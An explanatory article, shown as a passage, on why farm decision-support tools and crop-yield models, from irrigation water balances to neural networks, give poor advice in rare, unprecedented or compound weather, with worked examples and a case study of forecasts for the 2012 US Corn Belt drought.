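# Why farm decision-support AI fails in rare and unprecedented weather

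## What farm decision-support systems do and what they learn from

A farm decision-support system is software that turns weather, soil and crop data into forecasts or recommendations. Farmers use these systems to choose sowing dates, fertiliser rates and irrigation times. Governments and grain traders use them to estimate the coming harvest, and some insurers use them to decide who receives a payout. The software ranges from phone apps that add up daily temperatures to neural networks that process satellite images of a whole country. Almost all of it relies on numbers estimated from past weather and harvests. This helps in ordinary years, but in a year unlike the ones used for those estimates, the advice may be wrong when mistakes do the most damage.

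### One decision: irrigate tonight or wait

Many irrigation tools track soil water with a water balance, which adds rain and irrigation and subtracts the crop's water use, so that the grower can irrigate before the plants run short. Clemson University's *Irrigation Scheduling Methods* gives an example for sandy loam. After the excess has drained away, water makes up 23% of that soil's volume, and plants can extract it down to 10%. With roots 11.81 inches (30 cm) deep, the root zone holds at most (0.23 − 0.10) × 11.81 = 1.54 inches of usable water.

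The tool first needs today's rain, from a gauge in the field or from a nearby weather station. The gauge is the better source, because rainfall can differ widely within a few miles, as Alabama Extension, the state's university-run farm advisory service, points out. From the day's temperature, sunshine, humidity and wind, the tool then computes reference evapotranspiration, the water that a well-watered patch of short grass would have lost, and converts it for the crop in question:

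crop water use = crop coefficient × reference evapotranspiration

This is the first step that relies on past data. Clemson University's table gives maize a coefficient of 0.3 early in the season and 1.15 at full canopy, and such figures come from decades of field experiments. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published the standard set in 1998 in its Paper 56. *Updates and advances to the FAO56 crop water requirements method* (2021) reviewed the research published since then to revise them, and FAO launched a second edition of the guide in September 2025, according to AIAM's *FAO Irrigation and Drainage Paper 56* (2025).

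The coefficient depends on the crop's growth stage. The University of Georgia's SmartIrrigation apps estimate the stage from growing degree-days, a running total of how many degrees each day's mean temperature is above the minimum the crop needs to grow. The number of degree-days a variety needs before it flowers comes from trials in earlier seasons.

On the second day of the Clemson example, reference evapotranspiration is 0.20 inches and the crop coefficient is 0.40, so the crop withdraws 0.08 inches. After 13 days of such withdrawals and one shower, 0.79 of the 1.54 inches of usable water remains, and the crop has used 49%. Growers typically irrigate when the crop has used half the usable water, so in the example the grower applies 0.71 inches the next day. In one Alabama maize field, the threshold was 40% early on and 35% in the weeks before silking, when water demand peaks. Such thresholds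 come from experience of how much drying past crops tolerated.

Waiting another night is only safe if the next few days are mild, so the tool also needs a forecast. The US National Weather Service forecasts reference evapotranspiration seven days ahead. Some tools instead use climate normals, the averages for each date over many past years. Slides from the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR, 2020) show that the university's CropManage service fills in future irrigations with historical values. UC Davis describes "average year" tables as the ready-to-use alternative to looking up current weather.

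An irrigation schedule based on normal weather can underestimate how much water a crop uses in a hot year. A plot from Alabama Extension shows that maize in the northwest of the state used more water during its reproductive stages in the hot, dry season of 2012 than the 21-year average. To illustrate the effect with invented but realistic numbers, suppose the roots reach 24 inches into the same sandy loam, so that half the stored water is 1.56 inches. With a normal reference value of 0.20 inches a day and a crop coefficient of 1.15, the crop uses that amount in nearly seven days. If a heatwave raises the reference value to 0.30 inches, the crop uses it in four and a half days. A schedule based on the normal value would then leave the crop short of water for about two days, possibly at flowering.

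In the last step, the grower reads the app's advice and follows or overrules it. At Fairhope, Alabama, in 2021, the maize app came close to its irrigation trigger a week after heavy rain, although the field was still saturated, because its water balance did not account for the time excess water takes to drain. Somebody had to look at the field to catch the error. The first irrigation came 12 days after the rain. Alabama Extension suggests that users enter imaginary rain until the ponding has gone. Over the whole season the app did well, and its advice matched the five days on which the farmers chose to irrigate.

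### The kinds of system

Process-based crop models simulate growth day by day, with equations for development, water, nutrients and light. DSSAT, WOFOST and APSIM are the best known. Australian grain growers use APSIM through Yield Prophet, an online service that the farmer organisation Birchip Cropping Group developed with CSIRO, the national research agency. According to *Soil characteristics and Yield Prophet® for better decisions* (2015), from GRDC, the country's grain research funder, the model runs on this season's weather up to today, then simulates the rest of the season with the weather of each past year in turn. CSIRO's *Yield Prophet* gives the length of the weather record as 100 years, so the grower sees about a hundred possible harvests. On 23 June 2026, these ranged from 2.6 to 7.8 tonnes per hectare for wheat at Hart, in South Australia, according to Hart Field-Site Group's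 *HART BEAT* (2026).

Each of those futures repeats the weather from the end of a past season. The simulated crop may enter that weather in a condition no earlier crop was in, so the method can cover some situations outside the record, but it can't simulate an October hotter than any the weather station has logged. The model's equations also depend on past data. *A Systems Modeling Approach to Forecast Corn Economic Optimum Nitrogen Rate* (2018) calibrated APSIM on Iowa field trials of 15 and 16 years before using it to forecast fertiliser needs.

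Learned yield models leave out most of the crop physiology and fit a statistical relation between past conditions and past yields. *CY-Bench*, by Paudel, Kallenberg and colleagues, provides a common dataset for building and comparing these models, with maize yields from 38 countries and wheat yields from 29. The inputs are weather, soil properties, soil moisture and satellite measures of greenness. The dataset leaves out pests, diseases, irrigation, fertiliser and crop variety, mostly because nobody publishes data on them at that scale. The soil-moisture series starts in 2003, so a model that needs it has little more than twenty seasons per region to learn from. Official forecasters don't depend on such models alone. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre combines crop models with analysts' judgement, and the US Department of Agriculture relies mainly on field surveys.

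The simplest decision-support systems use degree-day or threshold rules. Under the Hutton Criteria, British potato growers receive a late blight warning after two consecutive days that each have a minimum temperature of at least 10°C and at least six hours of relative humidity at 90% or more. Index insurance contracts use the same sort of rule to determine payments. Under the US government's Rainfall Index policy for pasture, a rancher receives money, without any inspection of the grass, when rain in the surrounding grid square falls below a chosen percentage of its long-term average.

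Advisory apps package these calculations for daily use. CropManage had produced more than 70,000 irrigation and fertiliser recommendations by late 2020. Chatbots such as Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, combine a large language model with a library of farming advice. Automated controllers reduce the steps between advice and action. FieldNET Advisor runs crop and root growth models, keeps a daily water balance and draws up a watering map that the user can send straight to the irrigation machine.

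In the strict sense, AI is software that derives its own rules from data. The EU's AI Act uses roughly the same definition, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. By this definition, learned yield models and chatbots are AI, while APSIM, the Hutton Criteria and a rainfall index are not. Controllers may or may not be AI, depending on whether they derive their rules from data.

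Whether a tool is labelled AI matters less than one might think to a farmer in a strange season, because older tools take their coefficients, normals and thresholds from the same past as the new ones. A crop coefficient is fitted to past observations, just as the weights in a neural network are. The network does differ in having vastly more of these numbers, which no agronomist can check one by one. Process-based models also contain some relations that hold in any weather, such as the conservation of water.

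### Unusual seasons and how often they come

A model's training range is the set of conditions its data cover. Any prediction outside that range is extrapolation, which fails for reasons that are more mathematical than agricultural. A rare event appears only a few times in the historical record. Examples include England's very wet autumns and winters of 2019/20 and 2023/24, which hit arable crops hard. A novel event is absent from the record. In May 2026 the temperature at Kew Gardens in London reached 35.1°C, the hottest May day on record according to FarmingUK's *Extreme weather costing arable farmers billions, AHDB warns*, and no model fitted to earlier British seasons had an example of wheat exposed to such heat so early in the year.

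In a compound event, several conditions combine to cause damage, and none of them needs to be extreme. A mild March followed by an ordinary April frost can destroy an orchard's blossom. The combination may lie outside the range of a system's training data even though each condition is well within it. An analysis by the Food and Land Use Coalition and two partners, summarised in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság (*Vakon repül az élelmiszeripar*), found that food companies' risk models usually treat drought, heat, flood and pests as separate events, and so understate the losses when one makes the next worse.

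The conditions a system meets in use can also drift gradually away from those in its data, a problem called distribution shift. *A half-century of climate change in major agricultural regions* (Lobell and Di Tommaso, 2025) measured this drift for five major crops over 50 years. Warming exceeded two standard deviations of the normal year-to-year variation on 45% of the area under summer crops and 32% of the area under winter crops. If temperatures follow a bell curve, only about one season in 44 used to be as warm as an average season in those places is now.

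England's harvests show the same thing. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a non-profit that argues for cutting emissions, ranks them since 1984 by the total tonnage of wheat, barley, oats and oilseed rape. After the 2025 harvest, ECIU's *England cereals and oilseeds harvests ranked* listed 2020 as the worst, 2025 as the second worst and 2024 as the third worst. It attributed the poor harvests of 2020 and 2024 to extreme rain, and that of 2025 to the warmest spring and summer on record. On 8 October 2026, ECIU's *England suffers worst harvest on record* ranked 2026 as the worst, after a dry April, early heatwaves and the driest July on record. FarmingUK's *England suffers worst cereal and oilseed harvest in over 40 years* (2026) puts the 2026 total at 16.03 million tonnes, compared with 16.16 million in 2020.

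Four of the five smallest harvests in 43 years have come since 2020. If bad years fell at random, the chance of at least four of the worst five landing in the last seven years would be about 1 in 750. That figure overstates the case somewhat, because ECIU chose the window after seeing the results, and because tonnage depends on how much land farmers sow as well as on the weather. In 2026 the oat harvest fell by 29%, but the planted area had shrunk by 21%. Harvest and yield can even move in opposite directions. Defra's *Cereal and oilseed production in the United Kingdom 2025* (2026), the farm ministry's final count, shows that the wheat harvest rose by 7.3% while yield fell by 1.7%.

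The yield anomaly, the difference between a harvest's yield and the yield expected from the long-term trend, is a better quantity for judging a model. English wheat yielded 7.2 tonnes per hectare in 2026, against a ten-year average of 7.9. If the average is used as the trend, the anomaly is −0.7 tonnes per hectare, or about −9%, which is bad but much less dramatic than "worst on record".

### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

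Nearly every test of a yield model uses the same three measures. The following example uses invented numbers for four fields, with one forecast for each field and two possible harvests, all in tonnes per hectare.

| Field | Forecast | Harvest in an ordinary year | Harvest in a drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 8.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

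Bias is the average of forecast minus harvest. In the ordinary year the errors are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, so the bias is zero. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which is 0.5 here. Squaring stops overshoots and undershoots from cancelling. R² measures the squared errors against the spread of the harvests around their mean. It equals 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared deviations from the mean), which here is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always guesses the mean.

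In the drought, every field loses two tonnes and the forecasts don't change. The bias rises to +2.0 and the RMSE to 2.06, and R² falls to 1 − 17/5 = −2.4, far worse than guessing the mean. But many authors compute R² as the squared correlation between forecast and harvest, which measures only how closely the two rise and fall together. By that formula, R² is 0.80 in both years, even though the model missed the drought completely and only ranks the fields as well as before.

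Real figures can mislead in a similar way. For the 2025 harvest, Lancaster, in *England has second worst harvest on record*, set the final estimates of AHDB, the growers' levy board, beside Defra's yields for five crops. AHDB had wheat at 7.6 tonnes per hectare and Defra at 7.0; for spring barley the figures were 5.8 and 5.0. All five estimates were too high, with a bias of +0.48 and an RMSE of 0.54. R² nevertheless comes out at 0.82, simply because wheat always yields far more than oilseed rape and the estimates got that right. (AHDB arrives at its estimates by surveying farms, so this was no failure of a model.)

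At Hart, the R² between Yield Prophet's mid-season predictions and the actual harvests is 0.801 over 13 seasons. This figure excludes 2021, when much of the grain was lost before harvest, but includes 2024, when the forecast range was 1.0 to 6.4 tonnes per hectare and the crop yielded 0.56. Rainfall in 2024 was low, but about a fifth of earlier years had been drier. A grower who had taken the bottom of the forecast range as the worst case would have been wrong, and the R² does not show this error.

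A hindcast is a fairer test because the model predicts a past season using only data from before it. For example, a model could be fit to data from 1984–2019 and then used to forecast 2020. Paudel and colleagues also want scores broken down enough to show how a model performs in years of extreme weather, because most of the years in an overall average are easy to predict.

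## Why past seasons are a poor guide to conditions outside them

Ordinary years dominate a yield model's fit for the same reason they dominate its score. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients that give the smallest error on past harvests, usually measured as the average squared error (the RMSE before taking the square root). This average gives every harvest the same weight, whatever the weather. Suppose the record has 29 ordinary seasons and one drought. Model A misses every ordinary season by 0.5 tonnes per hectare and the drought by 2 tonnes, so its average squared error is (29 × 0.25 + 4) ÷ 30 = 0.38. Model B gets the drought exactly right but misses every ordinary season by 0.7 tonnes, so its average squared error is 29 × 0.49 ÷ 30 = 0.47. The fitting procedure therefore selects model A. Squaring increases the drought's influence somewhat, because a miss of 2 tonnes counts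 16 times as much as a miss of 0.5, but the 29 ordinary seasons together still outweigh it.

Models that only forecast whether a harvest will fail have the same problem. *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure* (Sweet, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts a harvest as a failure if it is in the worst tenth for its location, so a model that never forecast a failure would be right 90% of the time.

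Some common refinements to regression favour ordinary seasons even more. *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought* (Gupta, Ming and Mohler, 2026) gives the formulas for models tested on the 2012 drought in the US Corn Belt, including Ridge, Lasso and Huber regression. Ridge and Lasso penalise large coefficients, which keeps a model from fitting noise but also pulls its forecasts towards the average. Huber regression counts a large miss in proportion to its size instead of its square, so a drought has less influence on the fit.

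It is possible to push in the other direction. Extreme Lasso raises errors to a power above two, and Gupta and colleagues gave the bad years 1983, 1988, 1993 and 2002 a bigger role in two of their models. But extra weight adds no new weather. On their measurements, the dryness of the air in 2012 went beyond anything in the earlier data, and no weighting of 1988 changes that. (1993 was the year of the great Mississippi floods, so it's an odd year to learn about drought from.)

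### A thousand counties in one drought

A drought that hits a thousand counties seems to supply a thousand examples. It supplies far fewer, because the counties share the same weather system, the same dry spring and much the same seed, and a model that is wrong about one of them will probably be wrong about the others in the same direction. If the errors of any two counties have correlation ρ, then n counties give as much information about the average error as this many independent ones:

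effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A thousand counties with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 2 independent observations. At a correlation of 0.9 the equivalent number is about 1.1, and at 0.1 it is about 10. Adding more counties can't raise it above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. This limit applies to the effects of conditions the counties shared. Some counties got hotter than others, so comparing them gives some idea of how yield falls with heat, but it can't show what the same heat would have done after a wet spring.

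If researchers test a model on a random fifth of county harvests, most of the test counties have neighbours from the same drought in the training data, so the test can overstate how well the model predicts a new season. One of Gupta and colleagues' Lasso models reached an R² of 0.79 for 2012 harvests when they trained it on other counties from that year, but 0.41 when they trained it on earlier years. Schlenker and Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, avoided this problem by holding out whole years. Their 105,981 maize harvests came from only 56 seasons. They fitted their models to 48 seasons chosen at random, predicted the other eight, and repeated this 1,000 times.

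The more flexible the model, the more it needs this kind of test. Sweet and colleagues point out that machine-learning models easily fit the similarities between neighbouring places and years, then do badly in new ones.

### What models do beyond their data

A model's behavior outside its training range depends on how it is built. Suppose a crop yields 10 tonnes per hectare, minus 0.06 tonnes for every hot degree-day, which is a full day spent one degree above the temperature at which heat starts to do harm. The recorded seasons have between 0 and 50 hot degree-days. In a season with 100, the crop yields 10 − 6 = 4.0 tonnes per hectare.

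A regression tree sorts past seasons into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no splits such as "more than 40 hot degree-days". It then forecasts the harvest for a new season by averaging the past harvests in that season's leaf. If the last leaf holds seasons spread evenly from 40 to 50 hot degree-days, its average is 10 − 0.06 × 45 = 7.3 tonnes. The season with 100 hot degree-days falls in the same leaf, so its forecast is also 7.3 tonnes, as it would be for a season with 1,000. A random forest averages many such trees, so it can't forecast less than the worst harvest in its data, which here is 7.0 tonnes.

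In 2012, Gupta and colleagues' tree-based models did worse than most of their linear models. But by the paper's definition of bias, the tree forecasts were too low on average, not too high, so the fixed prediction in a tree's last leaf can't fully explain why they did worse.

A straight line fitted to the same seasons correctly predicts 4.0 tonnes, but only because the invented response stays straight. Suppose instead that pollination starts to fail above 70 hot degree-days, and each further degree-day reduces the harvest by 0.12 tonnes. The harvest at 100 is then 10 − 4.2 − 3.6 = 2.2 tonnes, but the line still gives 4.0. No season with 0 to 50 hot degree-days could have revealed the difference. At 200 hot degree-days the error is obvious, because the line gives an impossible harvest of −2 tonnes.

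Outside their training data, neural networks often behave more like a straight line than a decision tree. Each unit in a network adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the common ReLU unit, that function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the network's output is made of many straight pieces joined at kinks. The training data determine where the kinks go, and beyond the data, where nothing sets another kink, the last piece continues indefinitely.

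Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks become straight lines along any direction out from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths, this happened almost as soon as the input left the training range. A straight line fitted to the predictions outside that range had an R² above 0.99.

How a neural network behaves outside its training range depends partly on the type of unit it uses. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports on three small networks trained on the curve x² between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge, which gives about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The network with sigmoid units, whose output has a ceiling, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units,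 which are common in the transformers behind large language models, also ended in straight lines on both sides. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

Networks with very many inputs may instead drift towards a constant prediction as the inputs become less like the training data. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and others that found this on eight datasets. The constant was close to the best single guess for the training data, which for a yield model would be roughly the average harvest. A network that takes in daily weather has thousands of inputs, so its yield forecasts could fail this way. The error would be harder to notice than an impossibly high or low forecast, because an average harvest looks plausible.

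| Model | What it does beyond the data | Forecast at 100 hot degree-days, in tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | Repeats the average of its last leaf | 7.3 |
| Straight line | Continues the slope | 4.0 |
| ReLU network | Continues its last straight piece | about 4.0 |
| Network that falls back to a constant | Returns to the average harvest | about 8.5 |

The last figure assumes past seasons were spread evenly between 0 and 50. All four forecasts stay the same whether the true harvest is 4.0 or 2.2.

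Rocha and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model can extrapolate correctly only if it can express the true relation exactly and the data are sufficient to identify that relation. The rule correctly states what can be guaranteed, but it is too strict a test of whether a forecast is useful. Their own GELU network followed the curve tolerably well out to twice the training range, and a grower needs only a forecast good enough to act on. But nobody knows beforehand how far outside the training range a model will stay that accurate.

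Xu and colleagues show that a ReLU network with several inputs extrapolates a straight-line relation correctly if its training data include high and low values of each input in all their combinations. If every hot season in the record was also dry, the network has no basis for separating the effect of heat from that of drought. It may then be wrong about a compound event such as a hot, wet season, even if the training data included equally hot seasons and equally wet ones.

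### Heat that averages hide

Whether a crop's response to heat looks linear depends on which temperature measure the model uses. A day at a steady 28°C has the same mean temperature as a day with twelve hours at 20°C and twelve at 36°C. If harm starts at 29°C, the steady day adds no hot degree-days, while the uneven day adds 3.5 because it spends half its hours 7°C above that threshold. Ten such uneven days add 35 hot degree-days, which would reduce the invented crop's yield by 2.1 tonnes per hectare. A model that uses only mean temperature gets the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same forecast.

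Schlenker and Roberts estimated how long crops in most US counties spent in each one-degree band of temperature from 1950 to 2005, and compared this with yields. Yields rose gradually with temperature up to 29°C for maize, 30°C for soybeans and 32°C for cotton, then fell much more steeply. Replacing one full day at 29°C with one at 40°C cut the year's maize yield by about 7%.

When extrapolated to a warmer climate, models that used daily heat gave very different results from one that used seasonal averages. For the end of the century under the slowest warming scenario, the models with daily heat projected average yield losses of 30–46%, depending on the crop. The model that used the growing season's mean temperature projected changes ranging from a 16% loss to a 3% gain. Both sets of projections kept crops where they grow now and left out the fertilising effect of extra carbon dioxide, so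 neither is a forecast of what farmers will harvest.

Xu and colleagues argue that networks extrapolate well when the nonlinear part of a problem is built into their inputs or structure, leaving only a linear relation to learn. Hot degree-days do this for heat damage. An agronomist who uses them as an input has already built in the bend at 29°C, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

The agronomist's threshold needs to be accurate, however, and 29°C is less certain than it looks. Hogan and Schlenker (2024), in *Non-linear relationships between daily temperature extremes and US agricultural yields*, repeated the analysis with three weather datasets. The best-fitting threshold ranged from 27 to 30°C for maize and from 28 to 30°C for soybeans, depending on the dataset. Models using daily extremes still predicted yields better than models using average temperatures on every dataset. But even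 with the best dataset, the error for maize in held-out years was only about 15% lower than that of a model without weather data.

Water supply changes the estimated effect of heat on yield more than the choice of dataset does. Dhaliwal and Williams (2022), in *Evidence of sweet corn yield losses from rising temperatures*, used records from 16,040 fields over 27 years and found that each degree-day above 30°C during flowering reduced yield by 2% in rainfed fields but 0.5% in irrigated ones. The review *Maize and heat stress* describes a study in which 32–34°C had little effect on irrigated maize, and lack of soil moisture largely determined how bad the damage was. Humidity also matters. Ting, Lesk and colleagues (2023), in *Contrasting impacts of dry versus humid heat*, found that heat-related losses in US maize and soybeans occur mainly with dry heat.

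Some researchers therefore base the threshold on the dryness of the air instead of its temperature. *Concurrent improvements in maize yield and drought resistance through breeding advances* uses vapour pressure deficit, the gap between the water vapour in the air and the most it could hold, and places the thresholds for maize at 1.4 kilopascals before silking and 1.3 during grain filling. A threshold of 29°C is best understood as a summary of mostly rainfed maize in the eastern United States. Software that applies it to an irrigated field or a humid heatwave is extrapolating, even when the temperature is not unusual.

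### When the crop changes as well as the weather

The relationship between weather and yield can change, as well as the weather itself. A new variety may lose 0.04 tonnes per hot degree-day instead of 0.06, a new strain of rust may attack a wheat that used to resist it, and earlier sowing may move flowering out of the hottest weeks. Both kinds of change count as distribution shift, but they need different remedies. A longer record helps if only the weather has changed, because it is more likely to include similar conditions. But if the crop's response has changed, adding older seasons can make the forecast worse, because they record how the crop used to respond.

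Sweet and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of weather. They took maize yields for the whole United States, simulated by two process-based crop models using weather from the early 1900s to 2016. From roughly the first 30 years, they picked ten simple weather measures and fitted a simple statistical model to them, then tested it on the more than 70 years that followed. The correlation between the predicted and simulated share of land with failed harvests was 0.75 to 0.91, an impressive result over such a long period of changing climate. But the simulated maize responds to heat by the same equations in 2016 as in 1902, which cannot be assumed of real maize.

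The evidence on real maize is mixed. Schlenker and Roberts split their data at 1978 and found the same response to heat in both halves, although average yields had roughly doubled. *Concurrent improvements in maize yield and drought resistance* found that breeders have since raised both yield and drought resistance. But a 2014 paper by Lobell and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues cite, reported that Midwestern maize became more sensitive to drought as yields rose. These results may not contradict each other, since they cover different years and measure different stresses, but they leave modellers without a safe default assumption about how stress tolerance changes as yields rise.

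A regression on past yields can't separate the effect of rising carbon dioxide from the effects of better seed and machinery. Carbon dioxide is spread evenly through the atmosphere and rises a little every year, while seed and machinery also improve gradually. Schlenker and Roberts left carbon dioxide out for this reason.

A change in how a crop responds to weather is also harder to detect during the season. If the crop is a new variety and the season has 30 hot degree-days, well within the record, software that checks for unfamiliar weather will find nothing wrong, and the first sign of a problem may be the harvest.

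### Why simulating the crop helps, and when it doesn't

Process-based crop models have an advantage in unusual seasons because some of their equations don't depend on past records. If a soil holds 60 mm of usable water, no rain falls and the crop draws a steady 8 mm a day, the water is gone after seven and a half days, even if no crop in that district has ever used 8 mm a day. A learned yield model has to infer this from past droughts, and its training data may not include any that were severe enough.

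Some evidence suggests that the simulated crops respond to heat for the right reasons. *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures* (Schauberger, 2017) applied the same regression to observed US yields and to yields from a group of crop models, and found that high temperatures lowered both. This is better evidence than a good fit to average yields, because a model can match the average while getting the effect of heat wrong.

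Still, a crop model can predict the direction of an effect correctly and get its size wrong. Sweet and colleagues cite findings that crop models underestimate the damage from heat and drought extremes, and that their projections of climate impacts differ widely. A model's water balance may hold in any weather, but its equation for how fast leaves grow comes from experiments. If those experiments stopped at 34°C, the model is extrapolating at 38°C, just as a regression would. Schlenker and Roberts complained in 2009 that they knew of no study that had tested a crop simulation on data other than those used to calibrate it.

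Omitting a process from a crop model causes larger errors than representing it inaccurately. Roots need oxygen from the air in the soil, and they run short of it when water fills the pores. A model without an equation for this treats saturated soil only as a plentiful water supply, so it predicts a healthy crop even when the wet soil is killing the real one. A model that omits a fungal disease that spreads in warm, wet weather makes the same kind of error, and the French wheat harvest of 2016 failed in a season of this sort. Because the processes that modellers leave out mostly damage crops, the resulting yield forecasts are usually too high.

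The two approaches can be combined, for instance by using the soil water from a crop simulation as an input to a learned model. This can work well, but Sweet and colleagues warn that badly specified built-in knowledge can make predictions worse. A learned model that relies on simulated soil water will also be wrong whenever the simulation mishandles a flood.

### A decision that thirty seasons can't settle

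A forecast only matters through what somebody does with it, and here rare events cause a problem that no choice of model removes. Suppose that protecting an orchard against spring frost costs 500 per hectare each season, in any currency, and saves a crop worth 10,000 if a damaging frost comes. If the chance of such a frost is p, protection saves p × 10,000 on average. It pays when

p > 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%

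The grower has 30 seasons of records and no damaging frost in any of them. The simplest estimate of the risk is 0 ÷ 30 = 0%, so the advice is not to protect the crop. An estimate of zero is too confident. Laplace's rule, a common correction, adds one imaginary season with frost and one without, which raises the estimate to (0 + 1) ÷ (30 + 2) = 3.1%, but the advice is still not to protect.

A record of 30 frost-free seasons doesn't rule out a substantial risk of frost. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p is 9.5%, the usual 95% upper bound. At that risk, going without protection costs an average of 950 a year, nearly twice the price of protection. If the true risk were exactly 5%, a grower would still see 30 frost-free seasons about 21% of the time. Pushing the upper bound below 5% would take 59 frost-free seasons, and by then the early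 ones would come from a different climate, in which the trees probably flowered on different dates.

A grower who cares only about average profit can ignore the upper bound and act on the best single estimate, but that estimate depends on more than the 30 seasons. Laplace's rule gives 3.1%, below the 5% at which protection pays, but it assumes that, before looking at the record, every risk from 0 to 100% was equally likely. That assumption is part of the rule and isn't based on the orchard. Suppose a neighbouring valley had 5 damaging frosts in 50 seasons. If the two valleys are alike and the grower combines the records, the estimate is 5 ÷ 80 = 6.3%, and protection pays. The decision therefore depends on how similar the valleys are, and the 30 seasons contain almost no information about that. If one lost crop would bankrupt the grower, there is reason to protect even at a risk well below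 5%.

Average squared error is also a poor guide to such a choice because it counts forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount as equally bad. In the orchard, unnecessary protection wastes 500, but failing to protect against a frost costs 9,500 more than protection would have, which is 19 times as much.

### Borrowing seasons from other regions

The best reply to the problems above is to train on data from other places, such as the neighbouring valley, because weather that is extreme in one region can be normal in another. A summer that would be unheard of in Minnesota is routine in Texas, so a model trained on data from both states doesn't have to extrapolate to handle one. Pooling also raises the effective sample size, since droughts on different continents are closer to independent than observations from two counties in the same drought.

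For heat in the eastern United States, records from hot places are a good guide to hot years in cooler ones, so data from Texas can help forecast a hot year in Minnesota. Schlenker and Roberts found that maize responded to temperature in much the same way in northern, middle and southern states. They also got similar results whether they compared hot counties with cool ones or hot years with cool years in the same county. If southern farmers had found varieties or methods that cope with heat, the comparison between counties should have shown less damage than the comparison between years. It didn't, which suggests that they had not.

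Pooling records works less well across distant regions. Critics of these results pointed to Mato Grosso in Brazil, which is hot and had higher soybean yields in 2008 than the United States as a whole. But Mato Grosso had the best yields in Brazil, 2008 was an unusually good year there, and farmers don't plant soybeans in the hottest part of the state. This last problem affects pooling in general, because farmers grow crops where the crops do well. Even a hot country may therefore have few records of a crop under the heat that would ruin it.

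Regions also differ in ways that the data may not record. Schlenker and Roberts left the western states out of their main analysis of maize and soybeans because so much of the cropland there depends on irrigation, and when they analysed the West separately, the results differed substantially. In the sweetcorn data, ten degree-days above 30°C at flowering reduced yield by about 5% in irrigated fields and about 20% in rainfed fields. A model trained on equal numbers of both, with no information on irrigation, would predict a loss of roughly 12.5% for each, which is too high for irrigated fields and too low for rainfed ones. A model trained on the dataset of Paudel and colleagues could make the same error, because the dataset pools many countries and leaves irrigation out.

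Researchers can at least test whether a model carries over to a new region by leaving that region out of its training data. But according to Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, most yield models remain untested on places and years that really differ from their training data.

Even a perfect archive of the world's harvests would have gaps, because pooling records from different places fills in missing temperatures more easily than missing combinations of conditions. Southern Spain has had plenty of May days as hot as Kew's record May day. But wheat in southern Spain is nearly ripe by late May, while most British wheat has yet to flower. The two countries' combined records therefore contain hardly any cases of such heat in May reaching wheat that had yet to flower.

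## Yield models tested on extreme seasons they had not seen

The 2012 drought in the US Corn Belt is a hard test for a learned yield model. It reduced the national maize yield by about 13%, the air was drier than in any earlier season in the data, and county records show where the losses occurred. Gupta and colleagues fitted nine models to county harvests from 1980 to 2011 and used them to predict 2012.

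The models' inputs were each county's earlier yields and up to 16 daily weather measures, from 10 April to 6 November. This was the weather that actually occurred, right up to harvest. Somebody forecasting in July 2012 would also have had to guess August, so a real forecast would probably have scored worse. Converted from bushels per acre to tonnes per hectare, the results for seven of the nine models were:

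| Model | R² | RMSE | Size of average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Lasso | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.14 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | 0.22 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Ridge | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Lasso | 0.41 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Huber | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| VITA | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Taken together, the R² and RMSE figures imply that county harvests in 2012 had a standard deviation of about 2.6 tonnes per hectare. The random forest's error of 2.4 is barely smaller, so it did only slightly better than somebody who guessed the 2012 average for every county. (Nobody could have made that guess beforehand, because the 2012 average was itself unknown. An R² above zero in a drought is therefore a bit more impressive than it sounds.)

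### Wrong on average or wrong about the map

The squared error has two parts, one from being wrong on average and one from being wrong about individual counties:

RMSE² = (average error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

The random forest's predictions were shifted in one direction by an average of 1.2 tonnes per hectare. Without that shift, its error would have been 2.05, close to the Lasso's 1.96. It separated the better counties from the worse ones almost as well as the Lasso did, so its larger error came mainly from the shift. This is unsurprising because trees can only predict averages of past harvests.

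The direction of the shift is less clear. The paper's formula subtracts the prediction from the harvest, so the signs in its table mean that the trees predicted too little maize in the drought. They also mean that all three models tested on 2013 predicted too much, even though a drought had just lowered the recent yields in their inputs. Both results would make more sense with the opposite sign, so the table's signs may be reversed. If they are, the trees predicted too much maize in the drought.

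The Lasso missed the average by only 0.2 tonnes, and about 99% of its squared error came from errors in individual counties. An accurate average would have been useful to a grain trader estimating the total harvest, although it gives a county with little maize the same weight as one with a lot. It would have been much less useful to an insurer who pays out county by county. The accuracy may also be luck, since a single drought is close to a single observation.

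### What training on 2012 itself adds

Gupta and colleagues also fitted a Lasso using only 2012 data, training it on 80% of the counties and testing it on the remaining 20%. It reached an R² of 0.79, and its RMSE was 1.2 tonnes per hectare, compared with 2.0 for the Lasso fitted to earlier years.

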